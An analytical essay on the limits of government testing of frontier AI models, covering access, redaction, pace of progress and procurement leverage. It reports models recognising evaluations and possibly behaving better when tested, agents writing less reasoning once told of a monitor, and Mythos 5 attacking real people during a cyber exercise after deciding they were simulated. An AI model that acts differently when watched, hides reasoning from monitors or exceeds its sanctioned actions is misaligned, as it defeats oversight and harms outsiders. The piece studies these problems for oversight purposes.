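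In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays the story from the Financial Times and adds that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra the same week. Anthropic may not have had a free choice, because the White House asked developers that month to hold new models back from the British. A crash tester can buy a car without the manufacturer's permission, but the institute couldn't buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to vetted US organisations working on cyber security and the life sciences. Companies are likely to restrict their most dangerous models the most, so the models that most need an outside test will often be the hardest to get without permission.

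Testers who get access may not be able to publish their evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it, and METR found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

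NIST's face recognition tests also depend on vendors' consent, yet they have influenced the industry. AI safety institutes can also download models such as DeepSeek's without asking anyone, and can test any model on general sale through an ordinary account. But such an account gives access only to the version with its safeguards on, which isn't enough for many tests.

METR's terms suggest a partial remedy. An institute that can't publish confidential evidence could insist on the right to disclose that a company removed something, and whether the conclusions depended on the removed material. That would make heavy redaction embarrassing, but it wouldn't help with a developer that declines to be tested.

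### Tests that the product can recognise

NIST can rank face recognition algorithms because everyone agrees on what a correct match is, but nobody has an equally clear definition of a safe AI model. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI as an urgent need. Better definitions would solve only part of the problem, because some models now detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

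Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn up their pollution controls while it ran. Researchers measured exhaust on the road and found that the cars polluted more there than in the test. Investigators could also look for the software in the cars' code. AI models, by contrast, pick up the ability to recognise tests as they become more capable, without any engineer having to write it.

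On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In testing before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor.

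The 96% figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or acted on that conclusion. Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring the latter. For each transcript in its automated audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

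The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That matters a lot for anyone relying on the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and 1% of tasks it takes to be tests, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. The testers would measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

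If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about seven times higher than the measured rate. Discarding the runs in which it was suspicious would leave only 40 of 1,000, with about four cases of misbehaviour, too few for a precise estimate.

AISI and Anthropic have already run into this problem. After AI agents acted against people outside the test during the July 2026 cyber exercise, both organisations studied Mythos 5 and found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being evaluated. A hospital reading their reports can't settle a question that a government tester and a developer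 with full access to its own model can't.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the July exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as evidence of a flaw even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, because a tester who excused every attack that a model believed was simulated would have excused the one that reached an actual developer.

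A model that recognizes tests is less of a problem for tests of ability than for tests of conduct. It can't fake success at breaking into a network, so a high score is a reason to worry. It might hold back if it suspects a test, so its score shows the least it can do. Testers can also give a model two versions of a task, one of which looks more like ordinary use, and publish both results. Once a model is on the market, its record in real use is also evidence, as road measurements were for Volkswagen's diesels, but that evidence comes too late for deciding whether to release the model.

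### How far AI moves during one study

The earlier agencies worked slowly, and they usually had time to. A car design stays on sale for years, and silica dust is as dangerous now as it was in 1974.

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached as much as 27 hours. If the pace held for T months, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(T/3.6):

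| Cycle | Length in months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting NIST's first Cybersecurity Framework | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| An average full study by the Office of Technology Assessment | 18 | 5 | 32 times |
| The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C | 19 | 5.3 | 39 times |
| A full IPCC assessment, at the short end | 60 | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

The last row mainly shows how little anyone can extrapolate over five years, and isn't a forecast. It would mean models completing tasks that take a person about 1,400 years of full-time work, which no test could measure. The 18-month row is more useful. An agency that began a study of AI agents when they could do 27-hour tasks (a little over three working days) would publish it when they could do 864-hour tasks (about five months of work). Its advice on how closely staff should supervise an agent might be useless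 by then.

Tests become outdated as quickly as reports do. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of comparing models with people on 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. A million dollars is over a tenth of what Congress allocated to the US institute for the 2026 fiscal year. At METR's estimated pace, the best models' time horizon would grow from 27 to 32 hours in less than a month.

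There are good reasons to doubt that AI in general is moving this fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 of the tasks and 26 models and found that equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

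Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam calculates that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's real work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. This is a serious objection to using the time horizon to measure what AI can do in an office. It is less reassuring for a slow agency, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at METR's pace would put real work only a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the true lag is probably longer. But even if the doubling time were 7.2 months instead of 3.6, time horizons would grow nearly sixfold during an 18-month study.

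A better answer for the institutes' defenders is that some kinds of document age slowly. NIST kept all five of the Cybersecurity Framework's original Functions when it added a sixth ten years later, because organisations still need to detect attacks and recover from them whatever methods the attackers use. Rules about how soon a company must report an incident, or who can stop a test that goes wrong, don't depend much on a model's time horizon either. The speed of AI progress is a much bigger problem for findings about particular models, and for any safety threshold that depends on what AI can't yet do.

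### What a contract is worth to a frontier developer

The Defense Department was able to make NIST's security requirements mandatory for thousands of contractors because they needed its business. The adoption condition, C < qM + L + I + R, gives a rough idea of whether the same method would work on a company such as OpenAI.

Suppose the government wanted OpenAI to delay a new model by 30 days for testing, the longest access period in the June 2026 executive order. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), or about $109 million a day, so 30 days' revenue is about $3.26 billion. This is an upper bound on C, because customers would keep paying for older models during the delay and many would buy the new one a month later.

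For the contract at stake, a reasonable benchmark is the $200 million deal that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. That sum was the ceiling on what the contract could pay. To be as generous as possible to procurement, assume that OpenAI has a similar contract, would earn the full amount, would keep all of it as profit, and would certainly lose it by refusing. Then q is 1 and M is $200 million:

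$3.26 billion < $0.2 billion + L + I + R

OpenAI would accept the delay only if lower liability, cheaper insurance and a better reputation were together worth more than $3 billion. Lower liability is worth very little under current state law. California's maximum penalty for a violation of its frontier AI law is $1 million, an amount OpenAI took in about every 13 minutes.

A more realistic estimate of the cost doesn't change the result. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $6.7 billion in the second quarter. If a month's delay had pushed all of that growth back by 30 days, third-quarter revenue would have been roughly $8.8 billion, a loss of $1.2 billion. That is still six times the value of the contract, though it probably overstates the loss, because price cuts as well as new models contributed to the growth. The contract would justify the delay only if the delay cost less than about 6% of a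 month's revenue. But for a machine shop that sells mostly to the military, the same kind of clause could decide whether it stays in business.

The condition also helps explain why developers have signed testing agreements anyway. If an institute tests a model while the company is still preparing to launch it, the testing may not delay the launch, and C falls to some engineers' time. A modest reputational benefit is then enough to make signing worthwhile. So we would expect developers to accept tests that fit their own schedule but be much less willing to wait for results, which matches the public record so far.

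Private customers could put more pressure on OpenAI than the Pentagon could. At the third-quarter rate, customers who account for a tenth of OpenAI's revenue would pay it about $4 billion a year, more than the upper bound on the cost of a single delay. If enough banks and hospitals demanded an institute's test, as many buyers of face recognition software demand NIST's, OpenAI would have a strong commercial reason to wait for it. They have not done so yet, and each customer would have to believe that the others would also refuse to buy without the test.

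The government's power to stop sales could also matter more than its purchasing. Jones reports that the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos in the summer of 2026 because the Commerce Department worried that users could get around the model's safeguards. If refusing a test carried a 10% risk of losing 30 days' revenue, the expected loss for a company of OpenAI's size would be up to $326 million, more than the whole Pentagon contract. But stopping sales is a regulator's power, and the sceptics would be right to say that a testing institute relying on it had no such power of its own.

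### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon tried to use its power as a buyer to pressure Anthropic, a frontier developer, over how the military could use its models, not over independent testing. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department wanted to use them for every lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

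The negotiations failed. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

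Many buyers would recognise the Pentagon's argument that a military building a system around a supplier's software needs to know it will work when needed. The majority decided that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing some functions. Anthropic was trying to keep limits on uses it considered dangerous. Whichever side was right, the country's largest arms buyer used its leverage to remove a developer's restrictions. An institute that relied on defence contracts to enforce its guidance would depend on a customer that sometimes wants the opposite of what the institute recommends.

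Anthropic also held out. It reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, so the $200 million contract was worth roughly one day's sales. The designation could cost the company more than that, because it also affects defence contractors that want to use Claude for Pentagon work. Still, Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that losing a defence contract isn't enough to make a leading developer give up a policy it cares about.

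### Failures that people can learn from

Most of the older agencies improved their advice by studying past failures, such as car crashes and train collisions. Failures also created the political will to act, as the Chatsworth collision did for automatic train braking.

Learning from failures works only if society survives each one and they happen often enough to study. Some of the harms that AI institutes test for, such as a deliberately caused pandemic, might happen once and kill millions of people. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade. That is one researcher's judgment, and plenty of experts think it far too high, but no accident record could settle the dispute. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out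 only annual risks above about 26%, because a 26% annual risk has a 5% chance of producing ten such years in a row.

The IPCC is the main exception among the precedents because it has only one planet to assess and can't learn from repeated failures. It relies instead on physical theory and climate models. AI testers have no theory as reliable for predicting how a much more capable model will behave.

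But AI also produces many smaller failures that institutes can learn from, such as the July 2026 exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 test runs with Mythos 5. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. AISI's review and Anthropic's separate study of the incident together look much like an accident investigation, and other testers can use the results.

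Small failures will be most useful as warnings if they have the same causes as large ones. A model that attacks a stranger because it mistakes the stranger for a simulation is a warning about more powerful models that make the same mistake. A near miss in cybersecurity may reveal much less about biological weapons, where the first serious failure might also be the worst.

### Countries without a frontier developer

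NIST, OSHA and the Safety Board dealt mainly with companies that operated in the United States. Euro NCAP tested cars from Japan and South Korea, but those carmakers wanted to sell in one of the world's largest car markets. India, Singapore and the Gulf states host few or no frontier developers, so their institutes usually have to influence companies whose engineers, computers and regulators are abroad.

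Even Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could not count on seeing Mythos 5.1, and a smaller country has less to bargain with. A country that supplied 2% of OpenAI's revenue would bring it about $800 million a year at the third-quarter rate. If that country demanded a 30-day delay to a worldwide release, the delay could cost OpenAI up to $3.26 billion, far more than the market was worth, and OpenAI would do better to leave. If it asked for a delay only within its own borders, the cost would be at most $65 million and OpenAI would probably agree, but the country's own firms would have to wait a month longer than their foreign competitors. Such a country can therefore influence the version its citizens get, but it can't expect to change the model itself.

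These countries have other ways to gain influence. The Gulf states are financing and building large data centres that developers want to use, and could ask for testing rights as part of those deals. However, a government that has invested in an AI company also has a reason to want it to grow quickly. India has a very large number of users. Singapore takes a more modest approach that needs no leverage over developers, helping local organisations test the AI tools they use. A bank in Singapore can refuse to install a tool that fails, even though the bank has no say in how a Californian company trains the underlying model.

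Smaller institutes can also find problems that larger ones miss, such as weaker safeguards in Tamil or Arabic. These findings matter outside the institute's own country only if a developer or a larger institute acts on them, so smaller institutes probably gain more from testing jointly with others than from publishing on their own.

### Where AI institutes have the advantage

AI institutes also have some advantages the older agencies lacked. They need to persuade very few companies, whereas OSHA's rules and the Cybersecurity Framework had to reach whole industries. The US institute's five testing agreements already cover most of the leading American developers. Staff at an institute and a company can know each other by name, and the institute can find out within days whether the company has fixed a flaw.

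With so few developers, each one also matters more. If one of five withdraws, the institute loses a fifth of its coverage, possibly including the most capable model. But a refusal is also easier to notice. The news that Anthropic had bypassed the British institute stood out partly because OpenAI had submitted Astra the same week.

Many AI developers want government testing, whereas carmakers fought Euro NCAP and the chemical industry preferred to assess itself. Government testing gives developers access to expertise they can't easily buy. In Britain, AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers may still object to publishing the results or delaying a launch.

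The institutes can also run their own experiments, unlike the Office of Technology Assessment and the IPCC. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it can compare a new model with its predecessors using its own evidence. A legislator or company that doubts AISI's conclusion has to dispute a measurement, which is harder than disputing an opinion.

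The greatest practical advantage is probably that developers can repair software quickly. When crash testers find a weak door frame, the manufacturer has to redesign it, and the cars already on the road stay as they are. OpenAI fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and every user got the fix at once because the product ran on OpenAI's own computers. An institute can then repeat the attack to see whether the repair works. This advantage is lost once people have downloaded a model, because its developer can't recall the copies or stop users from removing its safeguards. For those models, an institute has to find dangerous flaws before release, when it depends most on the developer's permission.
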